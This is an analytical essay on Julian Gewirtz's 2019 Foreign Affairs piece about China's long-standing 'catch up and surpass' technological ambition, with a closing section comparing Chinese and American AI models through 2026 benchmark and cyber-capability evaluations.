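# Julian Gewirtz's "China's Long March to Technological Supremacy" (2019)

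## The essay, its author and the debate it entered

On August 27, 2019, the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* published *China's Long March to Technological Supremacy*, by Julian Baird Gewirtz, a historian of modern China. The essay seeks to explain why Xi Jinping, China's president, is so set on overtaking the West in technology. Gewirtz argues that Xi inherited the aim. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949, adopted the goal of matching and then overtaking the advanced countries in the 1950s, under Mao Zedong, and in his account never abandoned it. The Chinese shorthand for the goal is *ganchao* (赶超), "catch up and surpass."

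Gewirtz also argues that the party wants technology for more than money and weapons. Its leaders, he says, treat technical progress as an end in itself and as the final proof that China is a great power again. This is the more contestable part of the thesis, and it matters to governments that bargain with China. Rulers who see advanced chips as a test of their historical mission will probably spend more to get them, and concede less, than rulers who want chips only because they are useful.

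After a short introduction about American misjudgments, the essay has three parts. "Catch Up and Surpass" covers the history of China's technological ambition, from Soviet help for Mao's China to the early 2000s. "Silicon Marxism" covers Xi's version of that ambition, including the fields, AI among them, in which he hopes to pass the United States. "A Race Against Time" discusses the consequences for American policy. Gewirtz dates the ambition to the founding decade of the People's Republic, and he describes the market reforms of the late 1970s as a new method of pursuing the same goal.

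### The party and its leaders

The CCP has authority over the Chinese government. The party's general secretary is normally the most powerful person in the country, while the premier runs the State Council, which is roughly a cabinet. Xi has been general secretary since late 2012 and president since 2013. The presidency is a state office with less power of its own.

Mao led the party until he died in 1976, at the end of the Cultural Revolution, a decade of purges that badly damaged the economy. Hua Guofeng succeeded him briefly before Deng Xiaoping became China's most powerful leader. In 1978, as Yao Han (2017) writes in *Book Review*, Deng launched "reform and opening." In what historians call the reform era, the party let markets and private firms grow and let foreign companies in, but kept its monopoly on power. In 1993 it formally adopted the phrase "socialist market economy." Deng ruled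 without ever being general secretary. Hu Yaobang and then Zhao Ziyang held the top party post under him in the 1980s, and both lost it after student protests. Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi followed Deng.

### A historian of the 1980s

Gewirtz was about thirty when the essay appeared, and he came to the subject from the reform era rather than from technology policy. He had finished a doctorate at Oxford in 2018, as a Rhodes Scholar, and was now an Academy Scholar at Harvard's Weatherhead Center for International Affairs. He had some experience of government too. The Wilson Center's *Catch Up and Surpass*, which outlines a research project on *ganchao* that he took up in March 2020, lists a post under Barack Obama as special adviser to the Deputy Secretary of Energy. (Under Joe Biden he would go on to lead the White House team on China policy, according to the Belfer Center's profile *Julian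 Gewirtz*.)

Gewirtz's first book, *Unlikely Partners* (2017), grew out of his undergraduate thesis, as Harvard's Department of History noted in *Julian Gewirtz '13* (2016). It follows Chinese officials and economists between 1976 and 1993 as they looked abroad for ways to repair the economy. Han picks out a scene from 1985, when Chinese reformers met foreign economists on a Yangtze cruise ship. James Tobin, an American Nobel laureate, explained how a government can steer total demand through spending, taxes and interest rates. Edwin Lim of the World Bank and the Chinese economist Wu Jinglian then coined a Chinese term, *hongguan tiaokong* ("macroeconomic management"), to make the idea usable in a socialist country. The reformers borrowed heavily from abroad and adapted the ideas they took, but the party has since preferred to present the whole transformation as its own work.

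Gewirtz told The China Project's *Sinica Podcast* that while writing the book he kept coming across the name of Alvin Toffler, an American author of bestsellers about the future. He followed this up in *The Futurists of Beijing* (2019), an article that came out five months before the *Foreign Affairs* essay and supplied part of the essay's middle section.

Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980) divides history into three waves of change: farming, then industry, then an economy built on information, which he thought was just beginning. In this scheme, China was the largest country still in the first wave. Chinese reformers saw an opportunity, because if the third wave was new for everyone, a poor country might be able to go straight to it without first completing an industrial revolution. Toffler lectured in Beijing and Shanghai in January 1983. A Chinese translation followed in March, in a restricted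 printing of 3,000 copies, and circulated quickly among officials. On October 9 Zhao Ziyang, then premier, cited Toffler at a meeting of senior officials, spoke of a "New Technological Revolution," and told them to work out which stages of industrial development China might skip.

Party conservatives hated Toffler's theory because it held that machines do most to drive history, whereas Marxist theory holds that class struggle drives history and leads to socialism. A central propaganda publication attacked Toffler's book in February 1984, and the authorities banned it for a time, but Chinese presses still printed as many as a million copies between 1983 and 1988.

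Gewirtz's main claim is that Toffler fever had a concrete, lasting result. In March 1986 four scientists wrote to Deng, urging him to invest in advanced technology and using Zhao's phrase about a new technological revolution. Their letter led to the 863 Program, a state research fund with a projected budget of ten billion yuan for fields such as biotechnology, information technology and automation. Official histories credit Deng. Gewirtz worked from Toffler's papers and nearly 500 leaked documents on Zhao, and he found that Deng, in his handwritten reply to the scientists, had told Zhao to take charge. Many of the best scholarly accounts had quoted a version of the note with Zhao's name removed. Zhao had opposed martial law during the Tiananmen protests of 1989, spent the rest of his life under house arrest, and nearly disappeared from official history. The program's purpose also looks different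 once Zhao's role is known. Scholars had tended to see it as a military project, but Zhao wanted it to serve economic growth.

In the article, Gewirtz warns against making too much of the resemblance between Zhao's hopes for a "new leap" and Mao's leaps. Mao wanted to unify politics and technology, while Zhao treated technology as separate from politics and thought in terms of ten or twenty years of careful planning. The essay fits a little awkwardly with that warning because it places both men in a single lineage. I don't think the two views contradict each other, since leaders can share a goal and differ over nearly everything else, but the essay gives Zhao's program only two sentences and mostly leaves out the differences.

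### Two American views of Chinese technology

Gewirtz opens the essay with two attitudes, one hopeful and one dismissive, that he thinks events had overtaken. His example of the hopeful one is a remark George W. Bush made in 1999: "Imagine if the Internet took hold in China. Imagine how freedom would spread." The hope was common but not universal, even on the stage where Bush spoke. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, Gary Bauer, a rival for the Republican nomination, asked Bush why he would give China normal trade terms when Ronald Reagan had refused them to the Soviet Union. Bush replied that trade would give Chinese entrepreneurs a taste of freedom, and that democracy would follow surprisingly soon. Bauer objected that nobody would have said such a thing about Nazi Germany, and Bush answered with the remark Gewirtz quotes. Bauer was unmoved, and said a few minutes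 later that trade was changing America more than China.

Bill Clinton (2000) made the fullest case for it in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, a speech in favor of China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). Clinton described two ways in which trade might loosen the party's grip. Foreign competition would shrink the state firms that employed, housed and schooled much of the urban population, so the party would lose that means of control over people's lives. China would also drop its tariffs on information technology by 2005, making phones and internet access cheaper. He joked that censoring the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

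People now quote that joke as proof of naivety. *What Did Bill Clinton Say about China's WTO Entry?* (2020), a post on a trade law blog, defends the speech as more careful than its reputation, though wrong about the internet. That seems fair. Clinton said that membership would not create a free society overnight and did not guarantee political reform. He hedged much less on technology, saying that innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand." The party went on to build the Great Firewall, its system for filtering the internet, while Chinese information technology firms boomed.

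For the dismissive view, Gewirtz cites the headline of a 2014 *Harvard Business Review* article by Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan, "Why China Can't Innovate." Brookings' *The Ties that Bind*, a commentary on what appears to be the same article, highlights its complaint that the state controls universities too tightly and that too few people make too many of the decisions. The Diplomat's *Why China Can't Innovate* (2014), a separate article, argued that Xi praised innovation in the abstract while presiding over a system that discouraged it in practice, despite steep increases in research spending under his predecessor. According to RealClearWorld's *China's Smart Authoritarianism* (2026), an extract from an article looking back on the period, many prominent social scientists agreed and expected repression, censorship and corruption to keep China from ever catching up.

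Optimists and skeptics disagreed about China's future, but both assumed that a country cannot lead in technology without political freedom. Optimists concluded that China would have to open up, while skeptics doubted that it would and concluded that it would stay behind. Neither group had much reason to plan for a China that led in technology while remaining authoritarian, which is roughly the country Gewirtz describes.

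### The alarm of 2019

By the summer of 2019 many American officials had swung to the opposite view and saw Chinese technology as a threat to US economic and military power. Much of the worry was about Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In December 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, told NPR that Washington had worried for years about Chinese firms using stolen American intellectual property, and that Huawei would be a "major subject" of the trade talks with China, as Owen Churchill reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Bolton also warned of a "Manchurian chip," a reference to the novel and film about a brainwashed American who unknowingly serves a foreign power. The fear was that Beijing might control equipment inside Western networks.

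American pressure had mixed results. In February 2019 two important US allies signaled that they might let Huawei into their new phone networks anyway, as Pressman and Chandler (2019) reported in *Fortune*'s newsletter. In May the US government restricted sales of American technology to Huawei. Intel, Qualcomm, Xilinx and Broadcom then prepared to stop supplying the company, according to TechCentral, and stood to lose revenue.

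The trade war was escalating at the same time. On August 23, four days before the essay came out, Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that American companies were "hereby ordered" to start looking for an alternative to China (Fortune, 2019). It was unclear whether he had the power to order this. Later that day he announced that tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods would rise from 25% to 30%, and that a planned tariff on another $300 billion would be 15% instead of 10%. The Dow Jones index fell 2.4%, Michigan Public (2019) reported.

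*Foreign Affairs* was already publishing much of the debate over how to respond. Gewirtz linked to six other pieces from the magazine, three of them from that June and July, including one on why blacklisting Huawei could backfire and one calling the trade war the wrong way to compete. He accepted that China's ambitions were large and would unsettle other countries, but he objected to treating them as a surprise. If Xi had invented the drive for technological supremacy, a hard enough trade deal or a change of leader might end it, but if the drive is as old as the People's Republic, outside pressure is more likely to harden it. Gewirtz expected Chinese leaders to react to threats more forcefully than American policymakers were planning for.

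Specialists already knew a similar argument. Two years earlier, Evan Feigenbaum's *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism* (2017) had traced China's technology policy to the 1950s and argued that none of it was particularly new. Technonationalism is the view that a nation's power and security depend on its own command of technology. Like Gewirtz, Feigenbaum predicted that China would fight hard to keep its industrial policies. Gewirtz cites Feigenbaum's earlier work, and the two differ mainly in emphasis. Feigenbaum traces Chinese technonationalism to military danger, first from American threats during and after the Korean War and later from the Soviet Union's decision to cut off key weapons. Gewirtz gives more room to ideology, particularly a slogan that Mao took from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

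## "Catch up and surpass": the historical argument

*Ganchao* is a goal about rank relative to other countries, so the target moves whenever the leading countries move. People often confuse it with self-reliance, which means not depending on other countries for important technology. A country can achieve one without the other. China in the 1960s was fairly self-reliant but far behind. The United States leads the world in semiconductors but had only 11% of global chipmaking capacity in 2019, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding pointed out in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* (2023).

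Indigenous innovation (*zizhu chuangxin*) is harder to define. It usually means developing new technology inside China instead of copying or importing it, but Ding describes a long dispute over how strictly to apply that definition. Read narrowly, the goal is to need fewer foreign suppliers. A broader reading also counts the work of Chinese engineers who adapt imported technology. Asked in 2006 what the phrase meant, a senior science ministry official said the best translation was simply "innovation." Technonationalism, by contrast, is a belief about why developing technology matters, and officials in Washington or Tokyo can hold it as easily as officials in Beijing.

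### Borrowing toward independence

Gewirtz ties ganchao closely to self-reliance, which his project description for the Wilson Center called "an ultimate goal" of China's quest for wealth and power. In the essay, he points to the paradox that the party has sought independence by relying "above all on foreign technology and expertise." Soviet advisers helped in the 1950s. Later governments bought whole factories, required foreign firms to hand over know-how as a condition of joint ventures, recruited Chinese experts living abroad, and stole trade secrets. Gewirtz adds that a belief in righting the wrongs of imperialism encouraged the theft, though he offers no evidence for this in the essay.

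China depended heavily on foreign firms and expertise. In 2005 it passed the United States as the world's largest exporter of high-tech products, but foreign-invested firms made 88% of those exports, according to the economist Barry Naughton's *Bringing the Economy to Life* (2021). Even national champions are hard to classify as Chinese or foreign. An American citizen founded SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and Ding notes that Taiwanese engineers mostly ran it and Silicon Valley investors backed it.

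"Paradox" may be too strong a word, because a latecomer can borrow now in order to need less later. Chinese planners have said as much. Their fifteen-year science plan, adopted in 2006, aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology to 30% by 2020, measured roughly as spending on technology imports relative to spending on research and development. That ratio would not include stolen technology. Borrowing defeats its purpose only if the leading countries keep advancing, so that there is always something new to import, or if the supplier stops supplying, as Moscow did. In those cases the goals of independence and catching up conflict, because a government that cuts itself off from foreign technology becomes more independent but probably catches up more slowly.

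### The argument in outline

Gewirtz writes narrative history and does not number his premises, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. Mao took the goal from Khrushchev, who declared in 1957 that the Soviet Union would catch up with and surpass the United States.
2. The party kept the goal through every later failure and change of method.
3. Xi explicitly invoked it in 2013, when he called for an "asymmetrical strategy" to catch up and surpass.
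4. Ganchao is therefore the "essential framework" for understanding China's technological ambition, and technology is an end for the party as well as a means.

The conclusion goes well beyond the historical evidence for it, because leaders could repeat a slogan for sixty years even if something else better explained what they did.

### Where the goal came from

The 1957 origin is too late. Lenin wrote in September 1917 that Russia must either perish or overtake the advanced countries economically, and Stalin's government made "catch up and overtake" a slogan of its industrialization drive. Mao also had his own version before Khrushchev's boast, telling a party meeting on August 30, 1956 that China ought to overtake the United States within fifty or sixty years. Khrushchev seems to have supplied urgency and a rival's timetable more than the idea itself. In 1957 Mao promised to "overtake Britain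 and catch up with the United States" (Bequelin 2026, *Shooting the Suns*), so the Chinese slogan had an easier target than the Soviet one.

This correction does little harm to Gewirtz's thesis, since it makes the goal older. But once we look for its origins before 1957, it is not obvious where to stop. American Affairs' *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture* traces the ambition to the 1860s, when Qing officials began buying foreign ships and building arsenals after losing two wars to European powers. Feng Guifen, who originated the philosophy behind this Self-Strengthening Movement, thought China had only one thing to learn from the barbarians, "strong ships and effective guns." Japan then destroyed most of China's best fleet in the war of 1894–95, and many reformers concluded that copying weapons was not enough.

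One of them, the translator Yan Fu, changed how educated Chinese thought about time. In the traditional view, history ran in cycles, and each dynasty was at its best when it was founded and then declined. Yan introduced the European idea of history as a line along which societies advance. Ganchao depends on that idea, because one country can catch up with another only if both are moving along the same line. By the 1910s young intellectuals were championing "Mr. Science" against Confucian tradition, and two of their leaders, Chen Duxiu and Li Dazhao, went on to found the CCP in 1921.

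So the party's founders brought the wish to catch up with them. The rival Nationalist party appealed to the same sense of humiliation, and a Nationalist China would quite likely have wanted to catch up too. If that is right, Marxism and Mao explain less of the ambition than Gewirtz suggests, though they do explain some of its form, such as the state plans, the target dates, and the habit of treating progress as something a party can speed up. Gewirtz partly concedes this when he writes that Mao blamed China's backwardness on technology "like other Chinese revolutionaries and reformers."

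### Did the aim survive?

The Great Leap Forward, Mao's 1958 campaign to rapidly industrialize and collectivize the country, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Gewirtz says the party held on to ganchao even then, and evidence from Feigenbaum supports him. In the spring and summer of 1961, during the famine, a secret report on Japan's technical progress circulated among party and military leaders, who were arguing over whether to spend scarce money on conventional arms or on missiles and other advanced technology. The report showed how far ahead Japan was, and Mao decided in favor of catching up.

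Gewirtz next says that Zhou Enlai, Mao's premier, introduced the Four Modernizations (of agriculture, industry, defense, and science and technology) in 1975. Zhou was repeating goals he had presented to the legislature in December 1964. The earlier date again makes the goal look more durable, but in the years between, during the Cultural Revolution, militants persecuted, tortured and killed scientists by the thousand. Some of the victims had worked on the bomb and missile program, and American Affairs reports thirty suicides at a single nuclear center. China still tested a hydrogen bomb and launched a satellite in those years. The fact that weapons work continued while the rest of science fell apart fits Feigenbaum's explanation, in which military danger drives the pursuit of technology, better than it fits a general devotion to technical progress. Neither explanation does much to account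 for why Mao let the persecution reach the weapons scientists.

After Mao's death, his successors tried to modernize by buying foreign technology, under a plan that Gewirtz puts at more than $15 billion. Naughton shows how quickly the plan grew. Planners proposed $6.5 billion of imported plants in July 1977, then doubled the target twice, and by the summer of 1978 had approved $80 billion. Gewirtz's figure probably comes from a stage in between. All of these sums were aspirational, since China ended 1978 with $167 million in foreign reserves, enough for five and a half days of imports. It planned to pay with oil exports, which the petroleum ministry found it could not increase. The program collapsed within the year.

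Gewirtz describes what followed as Deng's "new approach to ganchao," built on "market reform, industrial policy, and economic opening." Naughton disagrees about the industrial policy, saying that China owed "none" of its success up to 2005 to industrial policy and planning. In his account, Deng's colleagues gave up a strategy of extracting resources from the countryside to pay for heavy industry, and growth came from giving farmers, small businesses and eventually exporters more freedom to operate. Planners kept writing five-year plans and discarding them halfway through. State intervention in particular industries fell to almost nothing under Zhu Rongji, premier from 1998 to 2003, who abolished most of the industrial ministries and declined to continue the big state projects in chipmaking, nuclear power and airliners.

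The government then changed course with its 2006 science plan. Officials adopted the slogan of indigenous innovation and planned sixteen state-funded Megaprojects, which revived all three fields Zhu had dropped (Naughton 2021, *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy*). Spending rose quickly after the 2008 financial crisis.

This is strong evidence against a seventy-year master plan, but weaker evidence against the claim that the aim persisted while policy lapsed. Zhu raised science budgets and spent heavily on elite universities. According to Feigenbaum, when officials complained to him in 1999 that China was falling behind the United States in seed research, he immediately approved 500 million yuan for transgenic plants. Still, Zhu shut down three flagship projects, so the aim cannot have constrained him very much. In Gewirtz's favor, Naughton writes that most analysts in the early 2000s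 expected the market course to continue. Someone who took ganchao seriously would have been better prepared for 2006.

### One slogan in 1983

Gewirtz reports that Zhao Ziyang invoked the need to "catch up and surpass" in a speech on October 9, 1983. The phrase was by then a quarter of a century old, but its meaning had changed almost completely. Mao had wanted to pass Britain in fifteen years, mainly in steel, by mobilizing the whole population. Zhao, with Toffler's third wave in mind, talked about computers and genetic engineering, and he asked research groups of economists and scientists to work out what to do next. When the legislature endorsed his program the following May, the stated goal was to "narrow the economic and technological gap" with developed countries, not to surpass them.

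Mao and Zhao share a fairly general belief that China is behind, that being behind is dangerous, and that with the right effort it might skip some of the steps. That belief is continuous, but Japanese reformers also held it in the 1870s and Soviet planners in the 1930s, and most governments of large poor countries probably do too, so it can't explain much that is particular to China. A more specific version of the aim, with named rivals, chosen industries and a method, would explain a lot, but that version changed from one leader to the next. Gewirtz's argument works best on a reading between these two, in which each new leader could use the slogan to justify starting again after the last attempt had failed. Zhao, for example, could present Toffler's ideas as a way to finish what the party had already started.

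### Xi in 2013, and the shock of that summer

Gewirtz is right that Xi used the phrase, but the date matters. Liu Li, who teaches science and technology studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, dates Xi's first "asymmetric" ganchao remark to a talk to the science ministry on August 21, 2013. Xi told officials that China lagged behind the developed countries overall. He wanted "asymmetric" measures especially for core technologies in which China had no chance of catching up even by 2050. "Asymmetric" here suggests picking particular fields instead of trying to match the leaders everywhere, and Xi was admitting weakness as much as declaring intent. By 2016 Liu could find six public uses of the idea. That is enough to show Xi meant it, though six is few beside the 188 passages in Xinhua's *习近平关于科技创新论述摘编*, an official collection of his remarks on science and innovation from about the same years.

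Two and a half months before the talk, newspapers had begun publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, which showed how American technology companies helped their government spy abroad. In *Driven to Self-Reliance*, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) argue that shocks like this one, and not a long-held ambition or Xi's arrival in power, turned China toward self-reliance. They collected 482,220 Chinese newspaper articles from 2005 to 2021 with "innovation," "technology" or "science and technology" in the title, and tracked how often two groups of terms appeared each month. One group concerned security ("information security," "network security," "data sovereignty"), and the other concerned separation from foreign suppliers ("chokepoint," "self-reliance," "indigenous research" and a similar phrase).

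Use of the security terms rose sharply after the Snowden leaks and stayed higher. Use of the separation terms began rising rapidly in April 2018, the month the United States barred ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from buying American chips, while talk of international cooperation leveled off and declined. After each shock, these concerns spread from mainly security-focused papers to papers of every kind. Official documents followed the same pattern. In 2014 Xi became chair of a new high-level group on network security, ending years of disputes among agencies over who was in charge.

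The team also checked whether the cause might be Xi. He became general secretary in November 2012, but the newspapers did not change right away. In a talk on March 4, 2013, he was still urging scientists to expand exchanges with foreign technology. The contemporary report, Xinhua's *Xi urges innovation-driven growth* (2013), is about growth and becoming an economic heavyweight. In a speech on August 19, he cited the American surveillance program by name. If Liu's dating is right, the ganchao remark came two days later. The best evidence that Xi was reviving a goal from the 1950s would then come from the same weeks in which he was reacting to Snowden, so the timing can't show whether Xi or Snowden was the cause.

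The newspaper counts are limited evidence, partly because a research assistant picked the terms by reading the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, after the events in question, which makes a jump easier to find. None of the terms is ganchao or anything close to it, so Tan and colleagues measured how the party-state talks about depending on foreigners, not how much it wants to overtake them. An old ambition and a new fear of dependence could easily coexist, and the team allows that Xi's theme of national rejuvenation worked together with the shocks.

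The study does count against Gewirtz's view of self-reliance as a constant goal. Tan and colleagues found that in the years after 2005 Chinese policy encouraged indigenous innovation but assumed that access to foreign technology would continue, and that the government backed away from that assumption when American actions made it look unsafe. This evidence suggests that Chinese leaders have consistently wanted to catch up, but that their desire to do it alone depends on how threatened they feel.

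### An end or a means

The best support for calling technology "an ideological end in itself" comes from Marxist doctrine, which holds that productive forces, meaning the tools, skills and labor with which a society makes things, drive history forward. In 1978 Deng declared science and technology to be among these forces, which gave engineers a respectable place in the socialist account of history. Xi uses similar language when he calls innovation "the primary driving force of development." In October 2013 he also described innovation as the soul of a nation's progress and one of the deepest gifts of the Chinese people, which suggests he sees it as more than a tool.

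Xi also talked about it as a tool. Three weeks earlier, in a passage Xinhua reprinted, he had told the Politburo that innovation was a necessity because a country of more than a billion people could not keep growing by using more resources. Zhao was blunter in April 1986, when he told scientists that advanced technology "is not an end in itself" and had to serve the economy, a remark Gewirtz had quoted in his earlier work on Zhao. Zhu, who gave up on airliners and chip plants, doesn't seem to have valued them for their own sake either.

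Gewirtz says technology is an end because it offers "final proof" of China's return as a great power, but that makes the return the end and technology the evidence for it. The claim is more plausible in this form. Feigenbaum relates that Deng, explaining why a poor country was building a particle collider, said nobody could call China "an influential great power" without its bombs and satellites. The largest known budget among the Megaprojects, an estimated 200 billion yuan, was for a passenger jet, although Boeing and Airbus were happy to sell China theirs. Prestige was probably one motive, along with the hope of a profitable industry and the fear of being cut off. Since all three were reasons to build the jet, the project doesn't show which mattered most.

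### The current plan

Official language has moved toward security and self-reliance since Gewirtz wrote. When Xi presented the five-year plan that began in 2016, he connected technology with national security once. For the plan that began in 2021, he called security "a prerequisite for development," Tan and colleagues note. The party Central Committee's recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan, adopted in October 2025, list a large gain in scientific and technological self-reliance among the main goals. But under that heading they also express the idea of ganchao in different words, calling for a marked increase in the number of fields where China matches or leads other countries.

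In 2016, before the current plan, China's leadership set three targets, which Liu lists: China was to become an innovative country by 2020, join the front rank of innovative countries by 2030, and be a world power in science and technology by 2050. The year 2030 is also the current plan's final year.

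## AI and the other technologies in which China sought to lead

A country can copy technology only while others are ahead of it. In Gewirtz's account, Xi thinks China must innovate at home to pass the West, even though copying was mostly enough to catch up. Gewirtz names AI, chipmaking, bioengineering and telecommunications as test cases of whether China can innovate this way.

Gewirtz also says that Chinese laboratories have an edge because of cheap capital with state support, world-class researchers, civil-military fusion (the sharing of technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies) and "less constraining norms." He lists these advantages in one sentence and doesn't say which fields they apply to or how much they help.

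Researchers seem to have helped China a good deal in AI. Academics from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, now one of China's leading AI developers, in 2019, the year the essay was published. Capital looks more like an American advantage. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's AI Index, put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Figures for private investment leave out Chinese state funds, but DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, grew out of a private hedge fund. The most famous Chinese case involving norms does not fit Gewirtz's argument well. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a year later a Chinese court sent him to prison for it.

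### Data and surveillance

Gewirtz's only specific claim about what AI needs concerns data. Citing a report from the think tank MacroPolo, he writes that China "may" benefit from having fewer constraints on experimenting with new systems. This is more careful than the popular view at the time, that China would win at AI because its 1.4 billion people produce a lot of data.

There is good evidence that access to government data has helped some Chinese AI firms. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese face-recognition firms that won police contracts. Firms whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance data later wrote more commercial software than firms whose contracts gave them less. But face recognition is an unusually favorable case, since police cameras collect exactly the data the software learns from. The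 language models that now dominate AI learn largely from text, much of it on the open web, so surveillance footage does little to improve them.

Gewirtz also warns about where the experiments lead, citing Xinjiang in a parenthesis. From 2017 onward, the authorities in this northwestern region sent perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims to camps. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there. Officers recorded behavior such as unusual electricity use or a habit of avoiding the front door, and the system flagged people for them to investigate. Much of the system relied on simple if-then rules and data that officers entered by hand.

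The worst case of "techno-authoritarianism" needed a great many police and a government willing to carry it out, but not much advanced AI. This supports Gewirtz's view that Xi values innovation for social control as well as national power. It is weaker support for the idea that surveillance helps China lead in AI, because a government can be very good at surveillance without getting far in AI.

### How far Chinese models trail

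Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), gets similar numbers with a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI estimates these values from the results of many tests, then looks for an earlier American model of about the same ability. In April 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about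 eight months old.

Eight months is a substantial gap. On CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, these scores imply that GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

The gap was somewhat smaller that summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model from June matched an American one from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. It put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the models it had tested through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

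Other estimates suggest that China has almost caught up with the United States in AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. Stanford's figure in April was 2.7%. In October China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put it at "around 3 percent" in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Later that month, however, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best American model at 58 and the best Chinese one at 46.

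Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI included private tests that outsiders could not have seen. V4 Pro scored 97% on problems from a public mathematics contest, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a private test of translating programs between programming languages it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers may train toward public tests, on purpose or because the answers have leaked. Public tests also tend to be older and easier, and when every model scores near 100%, the scores cannot reveal a difference in ability.

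In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of the score came from private tests or tests with hidden answers. The lead of the best model over the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12. This was close to an experiment on the effect of secrecy, but Artificial Analysis also made the tests harder, so secrecy can't explain the whole increase.

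Human votes show the smallest gaps between American and Chinese models. On the website Arena, people pick the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns their votes into Elo scores like those used in chess. Stanford HAI (2026) listed Anthropic at 1,503 in March and Alibaba, the highest Chinese company on its list, at 1,449. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that a Google model led with 1,527 in the week of November 16–22 and that the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer the Google model's answer to Kimi K3's about 56% of the time. That is plausible for everyday questions, which both models can answer well, but it is weak evidence about hard ones.

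Expressing the gap as a percentage makes this worse. Stanford probably calculated its 2.7% from two Arena scores, and Elo scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap by about two fifths without changing the models.

Counting the lag in months has problems too. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so there is rarely an American model of exactly the same ability to compare with. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer depends on whether one picks the next American model above, the next one below, or a smooth line through all of them. It also depends on the date, because a Chinese lab's lag is usually shortest just after a release, which is when people tend to measure it.

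First impressions of Kimi K3 were misleading. When Moonshot introduced it in July 2026, it "stunned developers," according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and alarmed people in Washington. A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another hacking test, K3 never took full control of a target in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Still, K3 got further in the simulated attack than GLM-5.2, which was only a month older and had stalled at step 11.

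Chinese developers were probably about four to eight months behind in mid-2026, and further behind on hard, unfamiliar work. They had clearly caught up a long way, but none of these measures shows them ahead.

### Where Chinese firms do lead

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noticed that a growing number of them were working at the open-weight frontier. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. These models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

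Chinese firms' lead in open-weight models needs some qualification. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model in the October index, and it beat every American model on one of the nine tests, a set of command-line tasks. But Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a lesser Anthropic model, at 36. Chinese firms also face little competition in this category from the strongest American developers, which mostly choose to keep their best weights private.

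### Computing power and copied answers

Gewirtz treats chipmaking as an industry China wants to master, but he never discusses computing power as an input to AI. Many people writing in 2019 also left it out, even though OpenAI had published an analysis in May 2018 showing that the computing used in the largest AI training runs was doubling about every three and a half months.

Chinese developers' main complaint has since become a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American labs, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as it will go, with Chinese firms that have learned to do more with less computing power and may give up some performance. Many of those firms also rent computers abroad. In November 2026,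 after Washington moved to restrict this, Moonshot expected that losing all overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to 12 or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

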